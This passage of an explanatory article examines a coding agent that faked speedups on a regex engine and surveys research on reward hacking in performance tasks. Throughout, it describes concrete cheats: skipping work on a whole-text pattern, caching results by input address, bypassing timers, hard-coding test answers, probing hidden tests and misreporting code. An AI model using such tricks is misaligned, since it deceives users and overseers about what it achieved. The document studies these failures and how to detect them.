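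| After another night | 1.5× faster on rebar | Luu didn't check |

Going from 1.5 to 1.4 times slower than the crate is a gain of about 7%, whereas going from 1.5 times slower to 1.28 times faster would have meant the agent had nearly doubled FRE's speed in a few hours. The agent may have achieved more than 7%, because some of the cheats that Luu removed could have already been in the code and made FRE look faster in the earlier measurement too. If the overnight version contained as much cheating as the one before it, FRE was about 1.2 times slower than the crate.

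### Two ways to cheat a counting test

Luu describes two of the cheats. One involved the pattern `(?s)^(.*)$`. The caret marks the start of the text, the dollar sign marks the end, and `.*` matches any number of characters between them, including line breaks because of the `(?s)`. The pattern therefore matches the whole text exactly once, whatever the text contains. The test was to count the matches, and FRE returned the count without reading the text.

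A count check can't catch this, because the count is correct. But nobody needs to count this pattern's matches, so the test is useful only for timing how fast an engine gets through a text, and FRE didn't go through the text. The shortcut would be easier to defend if someone needed the count, since an engine that can work it out from the pattern alone doesn't have to read anything. Even then, the engine would need to know already that the text was valid, because in rebar's Unicode mode a dot never matches invalid bytes.

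Such a shortcut can raise a score a lot. An engine that reads the text takes longer on longer texts, while the shortcut always takes the same tiny amount of time, so on a long text it can easily be thousands of times as fast. In a suite of 40 tests, a 10,000-fold speedup on one test raises the geometric mean by 26%.

The other cheat was in a test that is supposed to search line by line. An engine has to start and finish a separate search for every line, and for short lines this overhead can take up much of the time. FRE searched many lines at once, which avoided most of the overhead and let plain-string searches with SIMD instructions run through long stretches of text without stopping. The number of matching lines is the same as long as no match crosses a line break.

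Searching many lines at once is a good technique, and ripgrep itself uses it. But some programs get their text in short pieces, such as a server that checks each log message as it arrives, and they can't search lines they don't have yet. A line-by-line test shows how an engine will perform in such a program. FRE searched many lines at once in that test, so its result doesn't show how it would perform there.

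Both cheats are easy to understand once someone points them out, and Luu found them quickly without being a regex expert. Finding every cheat would be much harder, and any that remain could also affect his corrected figures.

### One run on one machine

Luu also ran the experiment only once, with one model. He had no comparison agent that worked without the instruction not to overfit, and none that kept working for the same time without being told about the holdout, so he can't tell how much either message affected the results. Some of the improvement from 10 times slower to 2.4 times slower may have come just from more work. The agent also kept changing the code while Luu was writing, and he warns that his plots may not match the numbers in his text.

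The holdout gives the Rust crate an advantage. BurntSushi wrote both ripgrep and the crate it uses, and has had years to make them work well together, which may account for some of FRE's deficit on ripgrep's benchmarks. With the proper interface, FRE was still twice as fast on rebar as RE2, the established engine by Russ Cox on which the Rust crate was modeled. On the holdout, according to Luu's follow-up, FRE roughly matched "2nd tier" engines. He doesn't name them, but if RE2 is one, FRE lost about a factor of two when it moved from tests it had trained on to tests it hadn't. That is close to the factor of 1.6 from the comparison with the crate, so in that case the crate's advantage on the holdout can't explain the whole gap.

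The machine, on the other hand, gave FRE an advantage. Luu ran the comparison on a Graviton, Amazon's ARM server processor, which supports newer SIMD instructions called SVE and SVE2, and the agent had written code specifically for them. Luu says this arguably made the comparison unfair, though he also sees such tuning as a real benefit of agents, since few people would bother to tune a regex engine for every SIMD instruction set. FRE would probably have done worse on a processor without SVE, which makes its poor holdout results more convincing.

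Luu also deliberately kept his supervision weak to see what would happen. Others use agents very differently. Eddie Aftandilian had long wanted to build a new regex library at Google, but the work was estimated at about two engineer-years and the company never built it. Agents have since written the code for one, called SafeRE, while Aftandilian divided the work into tasks, reviewed the code and corrected the agents' course. FRE provides little evidence about what to expect from a project like that, and is a much better guide to what happens when someone asks for a faster program, gets a good number back and publishes it.

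A single run is enough to show that a high reported score on a respected suite doesn't guarantee a fast engine, because that takes only one counterexample and no control group. It can't show whether a different model would have changed the interface, though.

FRE is twice as fast as RE2 on a broad suite, which would be a serious achievement for a person, even if some of that speed comes from overfitting and from cheats that Luu hasn't found. Its machine-code mode did better than the crate on holdout tests that repeated the same search and didn't count the preparation time. On more complex patterns that mode was often slower, which Luu attributes to the crate using clever algorithms where FRE's compiler falls back on naive ones. He later put it into ripgrep for his own long searches, where it was two to four times as fast on a few very simple searches but only about 7% faster on a representative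 set. In a separate test, an agent tuned the ordinary engine to his past searches and made it 2% faster than standard ripgrep on later ones.

All of these figures come from Luu and his agents. Nobody else seems to have published measurements of FRE. BurntSushi, who would be better placed than almost anyone to find the remaining cheats, doesn't seem to have commented on it publicly.

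## How often do coding agents fake speedups in controlled tests?

Luu's regex engine is one case from one model, but larger studies suggest it wasn't a fluke. When researchers ask language models to make code faster and then check the results, the share of fake gains ranges from about one in seven to almost three in four. Much of that range comes from what they count as fake. The low figure covers code that gamed the test, and the high one also includes code that really ran faster in the test but made no difference to the larger program.

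### Code for graphics processors

Most of these studies are about GPU kernels. A GPU, or graphics processor, is the kind of chip that runs most AI models, and a kernel is a small program that does one calculation on it, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Faster kernels are valuable because AI companies repeat the same calculations on vast numbers of chips. Kernels also suit automatic testing. A test program, called a harness, runs the new kernel and a reference version on the same numbers, then compares their answers and running times. The reference version usually comes from the machine-learning library PyTorch.

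In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" (CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs) that supposedly made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers tried some of the GPU programs it had written and found that the speedups weren't real. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper about training a model to write kernels, describes a memory flaw in KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks. The harness ran the reference version first, which left the correct answer in a block of memory, and then gave the new kernel the same block for its output. If the new kernel calculated only the first half of the answer, the second half was still there from the reference run, so the whole answer passed the check. A kernel could skip half of the work and look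 about twice as fast. The fix was to run the new kernel first, before the correct answer was in memory.

Repairing the harness doesn't help if the test inputs are too easy. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) tested seven models on KernelBench's 250 tasks. Each model wrote five kernels per task without being able to run them, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one. One task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. KernelBench tested it on a table of 4,096 by 393,216 random numbers, all between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. The kernel from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked whether the table had exactly those dimensions. If so, it returned the input unchanged, and the harness recorded a 374x speedup. Otherwise, it ran a real ReLU.

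Because of that second route, testing with tables of different sizes would not have exposed the problem. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the sizes and multiplied the numbers by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The shortcut fails when the table contains negative numbers. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the original check but failed a hidden one.

Some of those failures were ordinary bugs. In one kernel, GPT-5.5 calculated a variance by subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers, a well-known way to lose precision. The result was accurate enough on the original inputs but wrong on larger and smaller ones. The count of 35 combines results from seven models, so the rate for any one of them is probably lower.

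In the study's main result, GPT-5.5's kernels, the best of the seven sets, fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the original rules to 0.88 times under the new ones. Most of the drop came from correcting a mistake in the original comparison, not from catching cheating. The original rules ran PyTorch with TF32 switched off. This common setting, which programmers can turn on with one line of code, lets the GPU multiply matrices on faster circuits at slightly lower precision, so a kernel could beat PyTorch just by using those circuits. On tasks that chain several operations together, switching TF32 on for PyTorch cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only slightly, to 0.85.

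The hidden tests mattered more on single operations, where they cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 before any change to the PyTorch setting. The fake ReLU alone accounts for more than a third of that drop, because a 374-fold speedup on one task in a hundred raises the geometric mean by 6%. With both corrections, 453 kernels from the seven models still beat PyTorch. Two language models reviewed the kernels' code, and the researchers manually checked the ones that both had flagged. They counted four remaining hacks, fewer than 1% of the kernels.

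These models had only one try at each kernel, whereas an agent that can time and revise its code has many more chances to find a weakness in the harness. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker Nvidia ran such agents on 235 tasks taken from current AI models, after removing tasks with loopholes in their wording. Their checks flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions as reward hacking.

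One common trick exploited the way a harness runs each kernel many times to get a stable result. The agent's kernel did the calculation once, during the correctness check, and stored the answer with the memory address of the input. In the timed runs, when the input address matched, it copied out the stored answer. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes the same trick in a separate project, where it led to reported speedups of more than 1,000 times. Nvidia's harness now moves the input to a new address before every run.

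Other submissions interfered with the timing. Some put their work in a separate queue that the timer didn't track, so the clock stopped while the GPU was still calculating. Others replaced the function that reads the elapsed time. To catch the second trick, the harness checks before and after each run that its timing functions haven't been replaced. A language model also reads every submission for tricks that the automatic checks might miss.

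Lin and colleagues have another safeguard, which doesn't depend on anticipating the trick. For each task they estimate the shortest time that the hardware allows:

minimum time = max(calculations ÷ peak calculation speed, bytes moved ÷ memory speed)

A kernel that beats this limit is inspected. For the fake ReLU, the table holds 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, so reading it and writing the result means moving about 12.9 gigabytes. The GPU that Zhang and colleagues used can move 4.8 terabytes a second, so the work takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. PyTorch's own ReLU already reads and writes each number only once, so a genuine kernel could barely improve on it, let alone run 374 times faster. The limit can't catch a fake that takes longer than the hardware's minimum time, though.

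### A hidden test for faster kernels

The closest study to Luu's experiment is by the company Weco AI. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier experiment in which agents spent 100 steps improving each of 43 kernels. The agents used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025. They could see only how fast the kernel ran by itself. The hidden test measured the speed of a full AI training run that used the kernel.

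In 73.8% of cases the kernel got faster on the visible test while the training run got no faster or failed. That figure includes some agents that stopped at times to review their own work for cheating, and without such reviews the rate was 78.5%. The gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 points after 100 steps. (Luu's agent worked for a month.) Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents find most of the real gains early and then increasingly select changes that only help the visible score.

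The 73.8% figure overestimates cheating. Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of the training time and an agent honestly doubles its speed. Training then takes 1% less time. If random variation between runs hid that gain, as it easily could, the study would record a reward hack. The figure better reflects how often a gain on a small test fails to show up in the larger program, which is what a buyer would care about.

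A second experiment in the same paper mostly avoids this problem. Agents worked on ten optimization puzzles, such as packing and scheduling, and the hidden test was an ordinary holdout, a larger set of cases of the same puzzle. In 46.8% of runs, the agents improved their visible score without improving the hidden one. The rate is uncertain because there were only ten puzzles, and in runs without self-review it ranged from 33% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 56% for GPT-5.1-Codex. Still, the result suggests that overfitting like FRE's is common even without tampering.

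### Making existing programs faster

Kernels are short, but Luu's claim is about whole programs. Several benchmarks come closer to testing it by giving an agent a real open-source project to speed up. They compare the agent's version with the original and with human experts' improved version.

*PerfAgent* (2026), which uses two of these benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, reports that the most common hack is again to store results inside the timing loop. For example, if a harness calls a function 100 times on the same data, an agent can make the function remember its last answer. Only the first call then does any work, so the measured speed rises almost a hundredfold, but a user who passes in new data each time sees no speedup.

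To detect cheating, GSO asks a language model to judge each change, while SWE-fficiency looks for code that examines the call stack, the list of functions running at that moment. Code can use this list to detect whether the harness is checking its answer or timing it, then do the calculation only when the answer is being checked. Code that returns a stored result doesn't need to examine the call stack, so SWE-fficiency's detector tends to miss it, while GSO's judge is better at finding it. *PerfAgent* combines both detectors and reports a hack-adjusted score alongside the ordinary one.

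Storing answers can also be legitimate, as with Campfire's saved pages, so a detector can't simply ban it. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which included a manual review of suspiciously fast solutions, treats the boundary between legitimate and fake speedups as a case-by-case judgement. A company that runs one fixed workload may be right to tune its software to it. The paper suggests replacing the benchmark's contents with equivalent ones and checking whether the same idea still brings a similar gain. If the function name meant that FRE had a special route for one rebar test about web addresses, that route would probably fail this check.

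A speedup can also fail to replicate when nobody has cheated. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports repeated runs of human experts' improvements on different machines. Only 39 of the 102 improvements in GSO met that benchmark's own standards for a valid speedup every time. In SWE-Perf, only 11 of 140 did, because many of the improvements hardly changed the running time to begin with. In SWE-fficiency, 411 of 498 did. One failed rerun is therefore weak evidence that an agent faked a speedup, but FRE's tenfold deficit is far too large to explain this way.

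### Cheating on other tasks

Broader research on cheating gives some idea of how these models behave when speed isn't the goal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began to report clear cases in early 2025. The US standards agency NIST lists examples from METR's software and AI research tasks, in which models changed the tests or scoring code and accessed existing answers that the harness used for checking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that the models weren't confused about what users wanted and that they disavowed the cheating strategies when asked.

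On a METR task to speed up a script for training AI models, the cheating rate was 80% with the original instructions. Rogero (2026) reports this figure in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the risks of advanced AI. Rogero also cites METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a programming benchmark called MirrorCode, often making elaborate efforts to get the grading material.

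According to the same review, METR found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its main set of software tasks. On one task, the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Luu used this model for FRE, which makes the changed interface in the rebar tests less surprising. His experience may therefore overstate what another model would have done.

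Other studies also found widespread cheating, at rates that depended heavily on the setting. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

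Vaid studied teams, but something similar could happen to a single agent in a long loop. Each time Luu's loop restarted the agent, the agent found code from earlier sessions, possibly including cheats that nobody had removed. Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent treats its own old cheats as permission for new ones.

A long loop may also encourage cheating simply because a speed task gets harder the longer it runs. The agent uses up the easy improvements first but is still told to go faster. Rogero reports that METR and the researcher Kunvar Thaman both saw models that behave well on standard tasks start cheating on harder versions.

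*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered realistic shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering a function that helps judge the result. Cheating rates were much lower than METR's 80%. A model with extra reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) cheated 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a closely related model without it.

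### How training can teach a model to cheat

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever scored well. AI companies use this method heavily for programming because a program can score code automatically. The scoring program measures only what its makers thought to measure, so an attempt can score well by cheating, and training then reinforces the cheat as it would a legitimate solution.

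Speed tasks are especially exposed to this, because a fake speedup can be far larger than any real one. Suppose a model writes 16 kernels for the same task. Fifteen are honest and run at 1.1 times PyTorch's speed, and one is a fake that scores 374. Some training methods compare each attempt with the average of its group, which here is

(15 × 1.1 + 374) / 16 ≈ 24.4

All fifteen honest kernels score below average, so training makes the model less likely to write code like them. Developers can cap the score to limit this effect, but a fake kernel with a capped score would still outscore the honest ones.

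*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of fake that developers saw while training a model to write GPU code. In one, the code ran a custom kernel and then ignored its result. In another, the code contained an optimized branch that never ran, so PyTorch's standard version ran instead. Both made it look as if the model had written the kernel the task required, but neither made the code faster. The developers responded by automatically checking whether each piece of code could ever run and having a language model judge the rest.

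The models' written reasoning also provides evidence. Rogero quotes notes that OpenAI's models wrote while working on training tasks, including a plan to make a verification function always return true. In a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a version of OpenAI's o3 increasingly favoured, over the course of training, what it believed the grader would reward over what people had asked for. This is more worrying than a model learning a few tricks, because a model that has learned to look for the grader can do so in a new task with a new harness.

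Thaman's comparison of 0.6% with 13.9% fits this explanation, though it is only one pair of models. According to Rogero, developers can also use training to reduce cheating, by making the tasks harder to exploit and by penalizing suspicious actions, but neither method has eliminated it. A model penalized for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to hide its plans and keep cheating.

Any process that keeps whatever scores best can produce overfitting, even if the model never changes. In the main part of *SpecBench*, by Zhao and colleagues, agents built 30 kinds of software from scratch and faced hidden tests of how the features work together. During a long run on one task, a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line program that recognized each visible test and printed an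 answer it had worked out beforehand with an existing compiler. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software that managed the run kept the second program because its visible score was higher.

Such blatant cases were rare in *SpecBench*. More often, an agent built features that each passed their own tests but didn't work together. For example, a database might handle joining tables and grouping rows, but fail on a query that needed both. Most people wouldn't call this cheating, but it made the visible score just as misleading.

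### Do newer models cheat less?

Until recently it was unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero's September 2026 review cites two studies, one by the coding company Cursor and one called ImpossibleBench, which found that they generally do. But Cursor found an exception for OpenAI's GPT models, and ImpossibleBench found one for Anthropic's Claude models. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite trend in *SpecBench*, where stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores.

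These findings may not conflict. Some of the *SpecBench* gap comes from software that fails hidden tests because the model wasn't good enough to build a complete system, so a more skilful model can narrow the gap without being more honest. The same would apply to overfitting on speed tasks, because a model that knows more about regex engines has more ways to make them fast in general and less need to tune them to particular tests.

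Other results are more encouraging. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time on coding problems that are impossible to pass without cheating, compared with 45.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. On 6 December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

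The AI security company Gray Swan had published results to that effect five days earlier. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives, for 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that each variant ran five times. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. The table shows nine of the 20 models.

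| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates are uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But a difference between 1% and 50% is far too big to be noise, so any general statement about how often "AI agents" cheat is hard to defend. GPT-6.2 Sol's result is particularly relevant to Luu because the model is a later one in the same line as the model that built FRE. METR's June finding and Gray Swan's result come from different tests, so comparing them can't show how much the line has improved. But someone who repeated Luu's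 experiment today with the newer model might well see less tampering.

They might see just as much overfitting. Gray Swan's test covers plain cheating, which Faisal describes as interfering with the scoring, meeting a goal by means that defeat its purpose, or doing something off limits. In one scenario, the user asked for more free space in a shared file store, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using. Neither Gray Swan's overview nor Faisal's account mentions a speed task. An agent that tuned a regex engine too closely to the tests it was allowed to use would break none of the rules Faisal lists.

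Low rates in a test also may not carry over to ordinary use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting built to tempt it into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the setting was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. If a model can tell that it is in a test even without such a line, its published rate may be too low. The researcher calls the results very tentative, and they do not cover OpenAI's models.

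Across the researcher's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan rates the two models equally. Fable 5.2 cheated in so few settings that the researcher first thought the grader had made mistakes in those cases. On closer inspection, the researcher found that the model had falsely described the numbers in its own code.

The researcher then tried Fable 5.2 on a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involves speeding up part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The task had known weaknesses, and the researcher raised the target to make it harder to reach. Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the function the harness timed, and added many optimizations that suited only the test cases. This was a single task, but the result combined tampering and overfitting in much the same way as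 FRE, and Fable 5.2 was one of the models least likely to cheat in Gray Swan's results.

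## Does it help to tell an agent that hidden tests exist?

Instructing the agent not to overfit had failed, but Luu's regex engine did much better on hidden tests after he told the agent that they existed. An earlier experiment in which he did the same is better evidence because it involved many agents instead of one.

### Rebuilding Pandoc

In the earlier experiment, from August 2026, Luu set out to check a popular claim that agents work more cheaply in programming languages that need less text to express the same program. One of his tasks was to rebuild Pandoc, which converts documents between formats such as Word, LaTeX and HTML.

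In the original task, from *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), an agent gets a working program and its documentation but not its source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way without seeing the tests. Luu gave his agents those tests and scored their programs on separate held-out tests. Luu's version is closer to everyday programming, where people often tell an agent to keep going until all the tests pass.

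Agents cheated to varying degrees. Some detected a test's input and printed the expected output, even after Luu had told them not to cheat. Others wrote code whose branches followed the structure of the tests but could handle many variants of each one. Suppose all the visible tests about tables use two columns. An agent could store the right HTML for each of those tables, or it could write code that converts any two-column table but fails on three columns. Storing the HTML is plainly cheating, but the two-column converter could pass for unfinished work. Luu didn't want to judge thousands of such cases or have a language model do it. A holdout makes that unnecessary because brittle code scores badly on it.

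Telling agents not to cheat didn't prevent blatant cheating. Several agents reached 100% on the visible tests with code so brittle that Luu calls it useless. He then told agents that a holdout test set would decide their grade. At the highest effort setting, none of them scored 100% on the visible tests after one turn, but their holdout scores were substantially better.

The drop in the visible score makes sense, since an agent that stops hard-coding answers loses the tests it passed that way. The rise in the hidden score matters more, because a smaller gap between the two scores isn't always an improvement. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents worked on software for recordings of Quran recitation, and the gap was 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude. Codex's extra tuning to the visible data was wasted effort but did no harm. The difference between the two agents' hidden scores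 wasn't statistically significant, and Codex did slightly better once the researchers left out a component that depended on only two recordings.

Luu reports the Pandoc result in a footnote, without the scores or the exact wording of his prompts. He also expects his experiments of this kind to contain mistakes he hasn't found. The regex engine is a second case, but Luu writes that he hasn't tried enough examples to know whether the trick generalizes.

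### How well do bans work?

Most controlled research on this subject is about forbidding cheating. The results are better than Luu's experience suggests, but they vary a lot between tasks.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions, and an agent could pass them only by cheating. For example, if the instructions said a function should return 2, the test might require 3. The researchers tried four prompts on one set of short exercises. All four forbade changing the tests, and the strictest also told the agent to stop and explain any flawed test instead of writing code to pass it. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%.

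The same approach reduced cheating much less on tasks from real software projects with many files. With the strict prompt instead of a looser one, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 55% to 50%. A regex engine that an agent has worked on for a month is more like these projects than like a short exercise.

The strict prompt also gave the agent another option, which may explain part of its success. When Zhong and colleagues let agents on the larger tasks stop and flag a problem for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) separated the two effects by running eight models on nine problems with faulty tests, with 360 runs for each version of the instructions.

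| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| No instruction about cheating | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction against it | 16.9% |
| A tool for reporting faulty tests | 15.0% |
| A policy document | 9.7% |
| The policy and the tool | 5.3% |

The policy document forbade editing the test files and hard-coding answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that built Luu's regex engine, never cheated when it had this document, but Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more with the document alone than with no instruction. The combined version doesn't seem to have hurt performance, since the models solved about the same share of problems.

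Luu's ban may have failed with the same model partly because he forbade something vaguer. An agent can tell whether it has edited a test file, but there is no clear point at which tuning a regex engine to known tests becomes overfitting. The tasks also differed. Gomez's models hardly ever cheated on problems with correct tests, where an honest agent can finish the job. A speed task has no such end point, because the agent can always try to make the code faster.

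*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that resembles Luu's loop in this respect. In each round, a simulated user reported the agent's latest score on a machine learning task and asked for a better one. The agent could read a file containing the answers to the scored examples. Agents exploited those answers in 403 of 1,326 runs, mostly by copying them or training on them. When the user pushed harder, agents first did this in round 4 on average instead of round 20.

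In a separate comparison, explicit wording against such exploits cut the rate from 100% to 8.3%. The effect is large, but the comparison may have been small, since 8.3% is one in twelve. Copying answers from a file is also easy to recognize as cheating, like the acts that Gomez's policy named.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), where agents played games, every model cheated less as the rules became stricter, but even an outright ban didn't stop all cheating. Yang and colleagues told four models not to cheat on *ProgramBench* but gave them internet access. A panel of language models flagged three of the four for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original program's source code. The panel's members often disagreed, so those rates are rough, but the researchers still decided to keep internet access off.

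A ban can also become less effective when another instruction works against it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes a prompt that greatly reduced cheating on 30 impossible tasks. One adversarial sentence in the user's message undid most of the reduction. Luu kept asking for more speed when prompting the agent to continue, though these prompts weren't adversarial.

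Asking an agent to look for its own cheating is no more reliable than telling it that hidden tests exist. Zhao and colleagues had agents review their work after every improvement in the visible score. With this kind of review, the share of runs that improved only the visible score fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on GPU code but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on optimization puzzles.

### Hiding the tests altogether

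Another way to try to reduce cheating is to show agents no tests. When Zhong and colleagues did this, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Tests contain useful information about what a program should do.

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) measured both effects on a signal-processing task. Three agent systems worked with or without access to the code that scored them, including its fixed test cases. Access raised their scores by an average of 0.093 on those cases but only 0.009 on new kinds of signals. One system gained 0.066 on the new signals, so it had learned something general from the scoring code, while the other two each lost 0.020.

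As a compromise, Luu lets the agents keep the visible tests, which help them understand the task, but passing those tests is no longer enough. Zhao and colleagues instead added visible tests that combined several features, as their hidden tests did. This reduced the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 percentage points to 9 for a database, but widened it by 25 points for a C compiler because the agent struggled to satisfy so many demands at once.

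### Why might the announcement work?

One explanation is that announcing hidden tests changes the goal the agent infers. If an agent is told only about the visible tests, passing all of them looks like the goal, and hard-coding is a quick way to do that. A ban rules out some ways of reaching that goal but doesn't change it. Announcing hidden tests makes general code the best way to get a good grade.

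This fits the earlier finding that training had made a version of o3 favour what it believed the grader would reward. An agent can do this even when it understands what the user wants. METR found that cheating models generally did understand this, so merely explaining the user's purpose may not help much.

*SpecBench* offers some support for that. Its instructions already said that users would combine the software's features, and the hidden tests checked such combinations. Claude Code still scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Perhaps agents need to hear that someone will grade them on general use. But some of the gap probably came from tasks that were too hard for the agents, and telling them about the grading would not close that part of it.

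The other explanation is that the announcement only makes the agent do more work, because an agent that would have stopped at 100% on the visible tests now has a reason to continue. More work may also explain part of the regex engine's improvement.

Counting how much work agents do wouldn't settle the question, because honest work takes longer. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), attempts to cheat used 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as honest attempts at the same task, so an agent that stops cheating for any reason will tend to work more.

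Some evidence suggests that extra work alone isn't enough. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, more steps didn't close the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests. Luu later tested 26 prompts on another task, writing a decoder for the Zstd compression format, and "Make no mistakes" had no noticeable effect. But those agents had no visible tests to overfit to, so the prompt had less to correct.

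An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by starting four groups of agents from the same code, with the same token budget for each agent. The first group would get no further message. The second would be told only to keep working and check everything carefully. The third would be told that the program must handle inputs it hasn't seen, with no mention of grading. The fourth would be told that hidden tests decide its grade. The experimenters would then run the same hidden tests on every program, without showing any agent the results.

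If the last group did better than the one told to work carefully, more work couldn't explain the difference, because the budgets were equal. If the third group did just as well as the last, stating the real goal would be enough. More runs without a fixed budget would show whether the announcement also makes agents work longer.

Such an experiment would need about 200 runs per group to distinguish a 20% cheating rate from a 10% rate with reasonable confidence. Most of Luu's Pandoc runs at the highest effort setting lasted more than 12 hours, so four groups would take nearly 10,000 hours of agent time. Smaller tasks would take less time, but the results for bans show that findings from small tasks can carry over poorly to large ones.

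The announcement could also backfire by giving an agent that mainly optimizes for its grade a reason to look for the hidden tests. METR had already caught GPT-5.6 Sol building exploits to reveal some hidden tests. The ripgrep benchmarks Luu used are public. Anyone who tells an agent about hidden tests should keep them on a machine the agent can't reach, and preferably choose tests it can't guess.

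The hidden tests also need to differ from the visible ones in more than their exact inputs. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) set aside up to 30% of each problem's tests without telling the agents. Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven were cheats, three relied on shortcuts that don't work in general, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. But three other shortcuts by Claude passed the hidden tests too. Both sets came from the same collection, so a case missing from one was often missing from the other.

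### How a holdout wears out

A holdout stays reliable only while its results don't influence the work. Suppose a programmer checks the hidden score every evening and keeps whichever changes raised it. The program will gradually come to fit the hidden tests, even though the agent never sees them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same process with public test suites, where developers keep the changes that raise a score and discard those that lower it.

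Statistics can put a limit on the damage. Take a holdout of n test cases, each of which a program either passes or fails, drawn at random from the cases it will meet in use. The measured pass rate will differ a little from the true one by luck. If someone prepares k versions of the program before seeing any results, the largest error among them grows roughly like

√(log k / n)

This grows very slowly, because a large error is so unlikely for any one version that even hundreds of versions rarely produce one. If each version can depend on the scores of earlier ones, the error can instead grow like

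√(k / n)

With 10,000 test cases and 400 versions, the first formula gives about 0.024 and the second gives 0.20, leaving out constant factors.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this sort in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper about machine learning competitions. In a simple variant, the test has 10,000 hidden yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits 400 sets of random answers and sees the score for each. About half the sets score slightly above 50% by luck. The attacker reverses every answer in the other sets, so that all 400 are slightly better than chance, then answers each question by majority vote among the sets.

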